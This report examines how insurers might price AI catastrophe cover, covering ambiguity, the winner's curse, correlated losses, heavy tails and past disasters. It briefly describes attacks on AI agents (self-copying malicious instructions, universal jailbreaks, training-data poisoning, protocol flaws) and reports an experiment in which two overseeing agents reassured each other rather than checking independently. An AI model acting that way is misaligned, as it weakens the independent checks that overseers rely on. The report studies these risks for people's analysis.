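This sensitivity to extremes is also the rule's main weakness for AI. When Dietz and Niehörster removed the single most pessimistic Florida model, the premium at α = 0.5 fell from $11.3 billion to about $10.1 billion. With AI, one alarming forecast could raise the premium by much more, so the insurer would need a defensible way to decide which forecasts to include. Nobody has measured insurers' α. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer try several values and see which premiums it finds reasonable, so the choice depends heavily on judgement.

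### Grading confidence in the estimates

*Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) starts with the choice of forecasts. Bradley notes that one assessment of hurricane modelling used 972 models, while a leading modelling firm uses 13 for its preferred forecast. Rules such as α-maxmin take the set of models as given, so the insurer must first choose which models to include. Including every model that might be right may raise the premium above what anyone will pay, but including only a few may leave out the correct one.

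Bradley also objects to averaging. It makes sense only when the models rest on similar assumptions, and an insurer can't sensibly weight them by their past accuracy when the damaging events are so rare. His alternative is to arrange probabilities in nested sets. The smallest set contains the best estimates, and each larger set adds less likely ones, so the insurer can be more confident that the larger set contains the truth. The insurer decides how much confidence it needs, takes the smallest set that provides it, and charges at least the highest price that any probability in the set implies:

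*p* ≥ max(μᵢ + ι · σᵢ)

For each estimate *i*, μ is the expected loss and σ is the standard deviation of the loss. The number ι sets the charge for risk and depends on the cost of capital and the insurer's other policies.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical $500 million policy against the failure of a foundation model, assuming that any failure uses up the whole limit and that ι is 0.1.

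| Confidence required | Annual probability of failure | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | $6 million |
| Medium | 0.2% to 1% | $10 million |
| High | 0.05% to 3% | $23.5 million |

The same insurer might accept medium confidence for a $5 million policy, which it could easily afford to pay out, but insist on high confidence for a $500 million one. Research can also lower the price without changing the best estimate. If new evidence made the insurer highly confident that the probability is between 0.2% and 1%, its price for the $500 million policy would fall from $23.5 million to $10 million, even though its best estimate would still be 0.5%.

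Bradley wants scientists to grade the sets and insurers to choose the level of confidence. This division of labour suits hurricanes, where scientists disagree about models of a process they partly understand. AI researchers would find it much harder to agree where medium confidence ends and high confidence begins. The method would at least require them to state a range and defend its limits, which an insurer that adds 25% by habit never has to do.

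### The winner's curse

A careful insurer can still lose money if it competes with less careful ones. Suppose the true annual probability of a $10 million loss is 2%, so the expected loss is $200,000. Three insurers estimate the probability at 1%, 2% and 3%, and each adds 20% to its expected loss. Their quotes are $120,000, $240,000 and $360,000. The buyer takes the lowest quote, and the insurer that offered it loses $80,000 a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. The estimates are right on average, but the business goes to the insurer that underestimated the risk.

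The more insurers bid, the further the lowest estimate tends to fall below the true probability. If *n* insurers' estimates are spread evenly at random between zero and twice the true probability, the lowest will on average be 2/(*n* + 1) of the true figure, which is half with three insurers and a fifth with nine. Ambiguity spreads the estimates more widely, which pushes the lowest one down further. The winning insurer may not notice its error for years, because the loss is so rare.

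An insurer that understands the winner's curse will quote a higher premium than its own estimate implies, because it will win business mainly when its estimate is too low. Sharing data can also reduce the curse by bringing insurers' estimates closer together, though they may then all make the same mistake.

*Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated six insurers over 50 years. The insurers set their capital and prices by the α-maxmin rule, and the lowest quote won each contract. Bankruptcies came earliest and were most common when every insurer used α = 0, considering only the most optimistic probability. Fewer bankruptcies occurred in a version based on Lloyd's, in which the insurer with the lowest quote took half of each risk and others shared the rest.

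Competition also made cautious pricing hard to sustain, because insurers with a lower α could undercut the most cautious ones. However, some small insurers priced optimistically, with α = 0, and still did well. The simulation only approximates the winner's curse, because these insurers chose to give less weight to bad outcomes rather than simply misjudging them.

### What a quote of 6 to 10% of the limit means

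After talking to insurers, Trout expects that under a compulsory scheme, a few would sell AI developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for about 6 to 10% of the limit a year. He puts typical cyber insurance premiums at 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. He thinks catastrophe cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. The 6 to 10% rate is a guess, since no such scheme exists and nobody has reported paying it. Trout uses it to argue for a developers' mutual, which he expects to be cheaper.

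On a $500 million limit, the premium would be $30 million to $50 million a year. If the annual chance of a full loss is 2%, the expected loss is $10 million, and the premium is three to five times that. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the premium is 60 to 100 times that. A buyer who doesn't know the probability can't tell whether the premium is high or extortionate.

Nobody can infer the insurer's beliefs from the price, either. The two hypothetical insurers below both quote $40 million, or 8% of the limit, and both pay 10% a year for capital.

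| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of a full loss, in its view | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | $25 million | $0.5 million |
| Extra capital it needs | $100 million | $345 million |
| Cost of that capital | $10 million | $34.5 million |
| Expenses and profit | $5 million | $5 million |
| Price | $40 million | $40 million |

Insurer A thinks the disaster is fifty times as likely, but the insurer is large and covers many other risks, so the policy adds less to the capital it must hold. If an insurer had to hold the full $500 million against the policy, capital alone would cost $50 million a year at 10%, which is the top of Trout's range, even if the insurer thought there was almost no chance of a claim.

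Commercial reasons can also make an underwriter's quote differ from their beliefs about the risk. An underwriter who doesn't want the business may quote a very high price rather than refuse a client outright. Another may underprice a policy to gain customers and collect data, as Trout expects insurers to do where required limits are lower. Exclusions can make a policy cheap by removing the most likely disasters from its coverage.

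Differences between one insurer's quotes are more informative. If an underwriter quotes one developer 6% and another 10% for the same limit and terms, the underwriter probably thinks the second developer is more dangerous.

### Pricing from tests instead of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set AI prices partly from tests of each customer's system. In their basic formula, the expected loss is severity × probability × usage. Performance evaluations, which simulate normal use, would show how often the system fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, would show how much damage a failure could do. AI providers' records could supply usage data, such as the number of requests a customer sends to a model.

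If an AI customer-service agent makes 20 costly mistakes in 100,000 simulated requests and handles 2 million requests a year, the insurer can expect about 400 such mistakes a year. At an average of $500 each, the expected loss is $200,000. The insurer can often estimate the cost of a mistake from similar human errors, since bad financial advice from a chatbot may lead to much the same claim as bad advice from an employee.

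Trout and colleagues give two good reasons for using tests. Two products built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates because of their safeguards, and an industry average would hide this. Tests also measure the current system, whereas claims data may describe one that customers have stopped using. Insurers already do something similar with nuclear plants, where they have changed premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports.

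Tests are much less useful for rare disasters. If the agent made no catastrophic mistake in 100,000 simulated requests, the insurer could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 2 million requests a year could still produce up to 60 catastrophes. To be equally confident that the annual chance of a catastrophe was below 1%, the insurer would need around 600 million tests without a failure. Automation might make that affordable, but the simulated requests would still cover only situations the testers had thought of.

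Red teaming has a similar limit. A successful attack shows that at least that much damage is possible, but a failed attack shows only that those testers did not succeed with the time and methods they had. A criminal with a better method could still cause a larger loss, so red teaming does not establish the upper bound on losses that Trout and colleagues say it does.

The lead author's employer, an AI insurance company, would benefit if customers and reinsurers trusted prices based on tests. According to the paper, insurers can expect to learn from early audits which evaluations best predict claims, so the link between scores and claims is not yet established. Until it is, insurers have better grounds for using scores to vary prices between customers than to set the overall price level.

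Trout and colleagues accept that the greatest uncertainty is about accumulation risk. They think this risk is low today, or that exclusions can contain it, but they expect it to grow quickly. An insurer could give the same prompts to many customers' systems and count how often they fail together. This would reveal some of the defects the systems already share, but not one that the model's developer introduces in a later update.

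## Why losses that strike together are expensive to insure

An insurer that expects to pay $100 million a year in claims might have to charge $107 million for cover if the claims arrive separately, and $892 million if they all arrive at once. The amount above $100 million pays for the capital that the insurer must hold for its worst year.

### What a shared cause does to the price

Suppose an insurer sells AI cover to 1,000 companies. Each policy has a $10 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million.

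If claims are independent, the chance of more than 19 claims in a year is below 0.5%. The 99.5th percentile of annual losses, which European capital rules are based on, is therefore $190 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million of that from premiums, so it needs another $90 million of capital. If investors want a return of 8% a year, the capital costs $7.2 million. The insurer has to charge $107,200 per policy, or about 1.1% of the limit.

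Now suppose that every claim comes from one foundation model that all 1,000 companies depend on. The model has a 1% chance of failing each year, and when it fails, every company claims in full. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the 99.5th percentile loss is now $10 billion. The insurer needs $9.9 billion of capital, which costs $792 million a year, and the price rises to $892,000 per policy, or 8.9% of the limit.

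The table also includes two intermediate cases, in which the companies are split equally among three or ten models that fail independently.

| Cause of claims | 99.5th percentile | Capital needed | Price per policy | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cause at each company | $190 million | $90 million | $107,200 | 1.1% |
| Ten independent models | $1 billion | $900 million | $172,000 | 1.7% |
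| Three independent models | $3.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $359,000 | 3.6% |
| One model | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $892,000 | 8.9% |

Most of the saving comes from the first few independent models. Going from one model to three cuts the price by 60%, and with ten the price is fairly close to that for losses with separate causes.

When one cause produces every claim, selling more policies doesn't reduce the capital an insurer must hold for each. An insurer with a single policy would need $9.9 million of capital, the same amount per policy as an insurer with 1,000. A company that could raise money as cheaply as the insurer would do about as well to set aside $10 million of its own.

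The example assumes that the insurer knows the probabilities, has no other business, buys no reinsurance and pays no expenses. It also assumes that investors would supply $9.9 billion at the same 8% as $90 million, which is doubtful for a business with one source of ruin.

### Disasters just below the threshold

If the shared model's chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $40 million. The 99.5th percentile loss falls to zero, because 99.6% of years pass without a claim. Under the rule, the insurer then needs no capital and could charge $40,000 per policy. The price falls by more than 95%, although the chance of failure falls by only 60%. If the model does fail, the insurer owes $10 billion and has only that year's $40 million in premiums to pay it.

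Nearly all of the drop in price happens at the threshold. The price would be about $847,000 with a 0.51% chance of failure and $49,000 with a 0.49% chance. Nobody can estimate the probability of a model failure that precisely, so the rule makes the insurer's capital depend on a difference that the insurer can't measure.

Ordinary claims can mask the risk of a shared failure. Suppose each company has a 0.6% chance of a claim from its own mistakes and a 0.4% chance of one from the shared model. The expected loss is again about $100 million, but the 99.5th percentile is only $150 million. The price is about $104,000, slightly less than the $107,200 for a portfolio with no shared cause. By this measure the insurer is safer, despite having a 1-in-250 chance of losing $10 billion.

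Expected shortfall averages the losses in the worst years, while value-at-risk, the percentile measure, marks where those years begin. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes them as the two measures that regulators widely use in insurance and finance. In the version with only the shared model, the worst 0.5% of years consists of 0.4% with a $10 billion loss and 0.1% with no loss, so the average loss is 0.4/0.5 × $10 billion, or $8 billion. An insurer that based its capital on this average would charge about $677,000 per policy instead of $40,000.

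Neither measure helps with a disaster that nobody has imagined. An insurer that has never thought of the model failure implicitly gives it a probability of zero. Under the percentile rule, it holds the same capital as an insurer that has studied the failure and estimated its probability at 0.4%. The second insurer knows to charge the $40 million and can try to limit its exposure. But the rule gives it little reason to look for disasters rarer than 1 in 200.

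The chances of overlooked disasters also add up. Two unrelated causes that each have a 0.3% annual chance of triggering every claim have a combined chance of almost 0.6%, which puts the true 99.5th percentile back at $10 billion. An insurer that had thought of only one would calculate from that percentile that it needed no capital. Using expected shortfall, it would calculate $6 billion for the cause it knew about and include nothing for the other. Lloyd's limits on losses from particular scenarios have the same weakness, because they apply only to disasters that someone has written down.

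### When the average loss is infinite

Every claim so far has been for exactly $10 million. Real losses vary in size, and in some kinds of disaster a single loss can exceed all the others put together. Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* is greater than *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵃ

where *m* is the smallest loss counted and *a* is the tail parameter. When *a* is 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. When *a* is 0.7, it is only about five times as rare.

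If *a* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Suppose *m* is $1 million and *a* is 1. Losses between $1 million and $2 million contribute about $0.69 million to the average. Losses between $2 million and $4 million contribute another $0.69 million, because they are twice as large and half as common. Every further doubling adds the same amount, so the total never stops growing. When *a* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the average is $2 million.

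*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of *a* from many fields. They range from 0.6 to 0.7 in studies of nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and from 0.6 to 1.5 in a study of earthquake losses. For operational losses in eight business lines at banks, six of the estimates were below 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether the average is finite.

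Small errors in *a* also greatly change the estimated size of extreme losses. With a minimum loss of $1 million, one loss in 200 exceeds about $1.9 billion if *a* is 0.7, and about $6.8 billion if it is 0.6. The standard Hill method estimates *a* from only the largest losses, often the top 1 to 5%. An insurer with records of 3,000 AI losses would base its estimate on 30 to 150 of them. AI insurers are far from having such records. Trout and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars.

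The world contains a finite amount of money, so real losses have an upper bound. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that models with an infinite average often fit the data better than the alternatives. They also warn that adding a bound to the model can give unstable or misleading results. If *m* is $1 million and *a* is 0.7, capping losses at $100 billion gives an average of about $103 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion roughly doubles the average, to about $208 million, so an analyst who doesn't know the right cap can't determine the average.

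A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer by capping what it owes on each policy. With the same distribution and a $10 million limit, the average claim is about $4.3 million, however large the biggest losses are. An insurer that sells 1,000 such policies can't owe more than $10 billion on them, although it could owe more in total if it had also sold the same companies older policies that provide silent cover. The policyholders, their victims or the state bear the rest of the loss.

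Without a limit, a low probability would not make the risk affordable. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) considers losses with an infinite average that occur only after a rare trigger event. Even if the trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, one millionth of an infinite average is still infinite, so no premium would be high enough. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) similarly concludes that an insurer would need infinite capital to guard against such losses in the long run.

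Pooling can even make matters worse. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that combining independent losses with infinite averages can increase the chance of exceeding every threshold, high or low. Suppose an insurer can cover all of one risk or a tenth of each of ten similar, independent risks. The ten shares expose it to ten times as many disasters, but a disaster must be ten times as large to cost it the same amount. If *a* is 0.7, a disaster of that size is only five times as rare, so very large losses become about twice as likely. Policy limits restore much of the benefit of pooling, because they keep any single claim small relative to a large enough pool.

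Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, found that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, though the company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the largest cases grew from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths and tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts.

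These cases are weak evidence of a heavier tail. Some of the amounts are only what claimants have asked for. The largest loss would also tend to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution stayed the same. Trout and colleagues make a stronger argument from what AI systems can now do. An agent that can move money or change software has more ways to cause a $100 million loss than a chatbot that can only answer questions.

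### What could make AI claims arrive together

The best-known shared cause is a fault in one of the few widely used foundation models. But a model can also change insurers' losses by working well. Trout and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws could make cyberattacks more likely even for companies that don't use AI. Mythos has also helped defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to release 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that counted only the policyholders using Mythos would miss both effects.

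Policyholders that use different AI models may still share a cloud company and software tools. Agents increasingly move money through a handful of payment platforms, so a flaw in one platform could stop several AI developers' agents at once. Security researchers have already found a family of attacks on the tools that programmers use to build AI products. They found most of the documented flaws before criminals had used them on a large scale.

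Some weaknesses may be common to nearly all AI agents. Trout and colleagues describe malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards of many models. An attacker could also plant false material in training data used by several developers, or exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting agents to other software. By July 2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none had caused a major loss.

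A court ruling that widens liability can be costly even if claims remain independent. Suppose it doubles each company's chance of a claim in the example from 1% to 2%. The insurer would then expect to pay $200 million in an average year, more than the $190 million it had expected to exceed only once in 200 years. It would have collected just $107.2 million in premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely accepted safety standard would make such rulings less erratic by giving courts a clearer idea of reasonable care. Three of them, including Trout, work for the company that maintains one of the competing standards.

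Interactions among AI agents are the hardest source of correlated losses to model. Trout and colleagues cite earlier research that divides the failures from these interactions into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one experiment they cite, two agents received the same scam message and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then reassured each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing. If the first agent had been wrong, the second might have repeated its mistake.

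Feedback between agents could spread such mistakes much further. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another's sales, and AI purchasing agents at different companies might do something similar if each treated the others' orders as a sign of a shortage. The companies could all lose money even if they used different models, clouds and tools. An insurer would need to know which agents deal with one another, and nobody systematically collects that information.

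### How much backups and quick repairs help

Most companies keep a backup with a second model provider, and Trout and colleagues give two more reasons why these dangers may be smaller than they seem. Each provider offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and developers replace or repair their systems so often that a hidden flaw may not last long.

The value of a backup depends on the cause of the loss. The judgements in the table are rough, and a well-prepared company might do better.

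| Shared cause | Would a second model provider help? |
|---|---|
| Outage at one model provider | Yes, if the second can handle the extra traffic |
| Wrong answers after a model update | Only once someone notices |
| Cloud outage | Only if the second provider uses another cloud |
| Flaw in a shared software tool | No |
| Attack that works on most models | Very little |
| Change in liability law | No |
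| Feedback among agents | Very little |

Even in the most favourable case, thousands of companies might switch to the same backup within minutes and overload it. Trout and colleagues note that model providers don't yet have the large cloud companies' record of reliability. Existing safeguards, such as limits on each customer's requests, mainly help individual organisations manage their traffic. The paper proposes common rules for rerouting requests, and "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

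Companies that use different providers may still not be independent risks. In research reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026), the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even where providers differ. In the earlier example, dividing the companies among three independent models reduced the price from 8.9% to 3.6% of the limit. But if each company's 1% risk were made up of a 0.4% chance that its own model failed and a 0.6% chance of an event that hit all three models, the 99.5th percentile would return to $10 billion and the price to 8.9%, the same as with a single model.

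Spreading customers across several model families at one provider protects an insurer less than spreading them across several providers. A faulty update to one model may not reach every customer, but the families could still share computers, staff and security systems. The benefit also depends on how evenly customers are spread. If nine in ten use the same model, the others do little to reduce the insurer's largest loss.

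A quick repair can greatly reduce losses that build up over time. Suppose a defect costs each of the 1,000 companies $50,000 a day. If the developer fixes it after a week, the losses total $350 million. If nobody notices for 200 days, every company reaches its $10 million limit and the insurer owes $10 billion. Trout and colleagues contrast AI with toxic substances, which can produce claims for decades after exposure.

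But a repair can't reverse a payment or make leaked data secret again. Frequent updates also give developers more chances to introduce a new defect and send it to all their customers on the same day. An insurer might therefore prefer developers to fix security flaws immediately but release other changes to a small share of customers first.

### One $400 million loss or thousands of claims

Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, has said that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. He made the remark to the *Financial Times*, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* puts the single loss at $400 million or $500 million. Leung and colleagues quote him calling the larger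 danger "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich co-wrote Trout's paper, so his view is not independent support for it.

His contrast leaves out the size of the correlated claims, which matters as much as their number. A thousand claims of $400,000 each would also total $400 million, and insurers could presumably pay that too, although they might struggle to process the claims quickly. A thousand claims of $400 million each would total $400 billion. His warning is most convincing between these extremes, where insurers can afford each claim but not the total.

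Aon has since repeated its concern. Visavadia (2026) reported in November, in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*, that the broker saw failures at major technology providers as a possible source of systemic losses.

Correlation also weakens the usual method of paying for very large losses, dividing them among many insurers. If one company loses $400 million, twenty insurers might pay $20 million each. If a shared model causes the same loss at 1,000 companies, and the same twenty insurers cover them all, each insurer owes $20 billion. All twenty would then file claims with their reinsurers in the same week, and many would have the same reinsurers.

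## What insurers did before and after earlier catastrophes

Insurers have been surprised several times by large losses from causes they had overlooked or underpriced. Trout reviews their record on terrorism, nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and pandemics. He concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it, but fail badly before then. If he is right, AI catastrophes may be easier to insure than their novelty suggests, because insurers already know about them. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit if this were true.

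### Terrorism before and after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and attacks in the United States and elsewhere had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Vasiljevic and colleagues, many commercial policies covered terrorism as an "unnamed peril", a form of silent cover. British insurers had stopped including terrorism in commercial policies at the start of 1993, after a bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in London.

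The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, according to the Insurance Information Institute. They led to claims on property, business-interruption, aviation, workers' compensation, life and liability policies. Insurers that had spread their business across these lines found that one event could cause losses in all of them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* still ranks the attacks as the worst catastrophe for workers' compensation, business-interruption and aviation insurance.

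Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the reinsurer General Re, put its own loss at about $2.3 billion. Insurance Journal (2001) quoted him calling the free terrorism cover "a huge mistake". *Warren Buffett's 2001 Shareholder Letter* explains that this happened because General Re had based its property premiums on the past costs of windstorms, fires, explosions and earthquakes. In Buffett's terms, it had looked at experience (the claims insurers had already paid) instead of exposure (what they might have to pay).

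Prices then rose steeply. Knorr (2001), Chicago's chief financial officer, gave a US Senate committee the city's figures in *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*. Before the attacks, Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of war and terrorism liability cover at O'Hare and Midway airports. Its insurer cancelled the policy, and a new one would cost $6.95 million for only $150 million of cover. The price per $1,000 of cover rose from about 17 cents to $46.33, a 278-fold increase.

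That multiple probably exaggerates the change. A claim is more likely to use the first $150 million of cover than the next $600 million, so the first $150 million should have accounted for more than a fifth of the old premium. But even if it had accounted for the whole premium, the price of that cover would have risen nearly 56-fold.

Insurers cancelled war and terrorism cover at all airports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JWA insurance costs jump more than 60%*. Owners of other large properties could buy separate terrorism policies from a few sellers. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that these policies had limits of only $50 million to $150 million and cost 5 to 10% of the limit, or $5 million to $10 million for a $100 million policy.

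Some insurers still offered terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, so Trout and colleagues' claim that terrorism insurance collapsed, freezing construction and grounding aviation, is probably too strong. About two weeks after the attacks, AIG announced that it would offer airlines up to $1 billion each of war and hijacking liability cover, though it had not yet set a price or a starting date (Insurance Journal, 2001). Berkshire sold $1 billion of terrorism liability cover to several large airlines and insured the Sears Tower in Chicago for losses above $500 million.

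Fox News later reported a dispute over how scarce cover still was. A critic of the industry said that 70% of policies expiring since the start of January had been renewed, including some on stadiums and skyscrapers. Insurers replied that prominent buildings still faced high premiums and might not get cover at all. Both claims could be true, because an owner can renew a policy at a much higher price or on worse terms.

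### Nuclear premiums and the official estimate

Nuclear insurers seem to have been more pessimistic than the government. In 1975, the Rasmussen Report, an official American study, estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where one reactor running for one year counts as one reactor-year. A 1981 study for the US nuclear regulator, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, is Trout's source for what insurers thought. He reports that their premiums implied about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that would mean an accident every four years on average, compared with one every two centuries on the official estimate. (Trout calls the difference two orders of magnitude, but it is fifty-fold.)

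Trout also cites a 1992 study of actual accidents, which found that the insurers' figure had been more accurate. This is one of the few comparisons of insurers' apparent judgement of a rare disaster with what happened later, but it has several weaknesses.

Suppose that expenses and capital took up two thirds of the nuclear premium, roughly the share that capital took in Dietz and Niehörster's calculation for Florida hurricanes. If the 1981 study did not allow for them, the insurers' real estimate would have been nearer 1 in 1,200, still about 17 times the official figure.

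Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, two years before the study. If insurers had already raised their premiums in response, the 1-in-400 figure was partly a reaction to that accident rather than a forecast.

The insurers' estimate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year fits later experience in the United States less well. At that rate, American reactors would have had about ten core melts in the more than 4,000 reactor-years they have run since Three Mile Island, but they have had none. Reactors may have become much safer after 1979, so the insurers could have been right about the plants of the 1970s, but their figure would have been badly wrong as a forecast for the next four decades.

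The safety ratings that insurers use to adjust each plant's premium are easier to check. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool through which American insurers share this business, inspects plants to produce its ratings. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the nuclear industry usually keeps private. Inspectors can therefore learn something about which plants are riskier without waiting for a disaster, even if they can't say how often disasters will happen.

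The pool has been profitable, and its members have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Trout takes this as a sign of growing confidence. However, the most the pool will pay for an accident has barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation, so its members have become more willing to keep the risk themselves but hardly more willing to insure a larger loss.

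### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and cyber loss ratios

For cyber insurance, Trout relies mainly on the loss ratio, which is an insurer's claims divided by its premiums. Insurers typically aim for a ratio of 40 to 60%. He treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign that premiums may be too high.

In 2017, the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world. WannaCry caused insured losses of about $60 million, and NotPetya about $3 billion. Cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large premium increases afterwards. Trout infers that insurers had successfully priced in such incidents.

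The 2017 figure is poor evidence for this. At a loss ratio of 32.4%, $3 billion in claims would imply about $9.3 billion in premiums, but worldwide cyber premiums were still only about $9.2 billion in 2022. Most of the insured loss from NotPetya must therefore have fallen on other kinds of policy, or in other years. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. As with the larger losses of September 2001, property insurers had probably charged little or nothing to cover the cause of the NotPetya losses.

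The CrowdStrike outage tested cyber insurers only lightly. They paid less than a tenth of the United States' losses, if those losses were at least $20 billion. Losses from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which alarmed governments and security experts, were largely uninsured. Low claims after an incident may mean that insurers charged the right price, or that their policies left most of the loss with customers. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers profit partly from exclusions and sublimits (lower caps on particular kinds of loss).

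He also looks at the insurers that sell the largest and most complex cyber policies. From 2015 to 2017, only about the worst 5% of them had loss ratios above 100%, and even the hardest hit rarely exceeded about 130%. This is reasonable evidence that they can price ordinary claims, but it is little evidence about a disaster that would hit most of their customers at once, because none occurred in those years.

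Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised premiums. Trout attributes the increase to Covid-19. Criminals exploited fear of the disease by sending fake public-health messages, and companies moved staff to home working before they could secure the new arrangements. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, as one would expect if the pandemic was the main cause.

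### Covid-19 in life and business insurance

Life insurers plan for epidemics, using records of past outbreaks and models of how diseases spread. European rules also take pandemics into account when setting how much capital life insurers must hold. Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption, meaning income lost while a company can't operate, suffered heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply-chain failures that followed. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

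Better modelling may not explain the whole difference. Covid-19 killed mainly older people, who are less likely to have large life insurance policies, so a disease that killed mostly people of working age would have been a harder test for life insurers. Life insurance is also simpler. It usually pays a fixed sum when someone dies, whereas a business-interruption claim can depend on whether a virus counts as damage or how long a government keeps restaurants closed.

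### How well recognition explains the record

Trout distinguishes "known unknowns", which insurers recognise but can't measure precisely, from "unknown unknowns", which they have not considered. His known unknowns include cyber catastrophes, nuclear accidents and deaths in a pandemic. His unknown unknowns include terrorism on the scale of September 2001 and the effects of Covid-19 on cyber and business-interruption insurance. The table sorts the same history by whether insurers had charged for the risk.

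| Risk and type of policy | Did insurers charge for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, US commercial policies before 2001 | No | About $32.5 billion in claims across all lines |
| NotPetya, property policies | Probably very little | Large claims, some disputed for years |
| Pandemic, business-interruption policies | No, and many thought they had excluded it | Heavy losses |
| Pandemic, life policies | Yes | Manageable losses |
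| Cyberattacks, cyber policies | Yes | Profitable overall, with high claims in 2020 and 2021 |
| Nuclear accidents, liability policies | Yes | Profitable, with limited cover |

Insurers did much better where they had charged for the risk, but they had recognised some of the risks they did not charge for. Buffett wrote to shareholders that he had understood the danger of large-scale terrorism before September 2001 and had failed to act on it. Insurers that tried to exclude pandemics had clearly thought of them too, but they worded the exclusions badly.

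Trout's two groups therefore leave out risks that people inside an insurer know about but the insurer has not priced, limited or clearly excluded. AI losses under older policies with silent cover are often among them today. Scenarios can make underwriters aware of such losses, but General Re's experience suggests that this is not enough unless someone also has to change the policies.

The distinction is also too easy to protect from contrary evidence. Cyber insurers mainly cover criminal attacks, so 2020 and 2021 could count as bad years for a recognised risk. Trout attributes those years to an unrecognised effect of the pandemic, which keeps them out of the cyber record. Almost any bad year has some unexpected cause, so an insurer could explain away most of its failures this way.

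When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, the claims drove several insurers into insolvency. Insurers had recognised the risk of hurricanes there and charged for covering it for decades, but these companies had not charged enough or held enough capital.

A long run of profits would not show whether an insurer had priced rarer disasters correctly. If a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, there is about a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) that it will not happen in a given decade. Suppose it would cost $1 billion, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. One insurer charges $5 million a year to cover it, and another charges $500,000 because it thinks the annual probability is 1 in 2,000. Both will probably finish the decade without a claim, and the second may have won more customers. A decade without a disaster is only about 5% more likely if the second insurer is right than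 if the first is.

If a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, it would take about 600 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten years of data from 60 insurers cannot substitute for 600 years of data if the same event would hit all of them, because the data cover the same ten years. Good data on standalone cyber policies go back little more than a decade.

Exclusions make the record look even better. An insurer might collect $100 million a year in premiums and pay $50 million in routine claims, while a failure shared by all its customers would cost another $2 billion. Suppose the annual probability of that failure is 1 in 200. If the insurer excludes it, the loss ratio is 50%, which is no evidence of whether the insurer could have priced the failure. If the insurer covers it at no extra charge, the loss ratio is still 50% in 199 years out of 200, and 2,050% in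 the other.

### Overreaction, learning and lost capital

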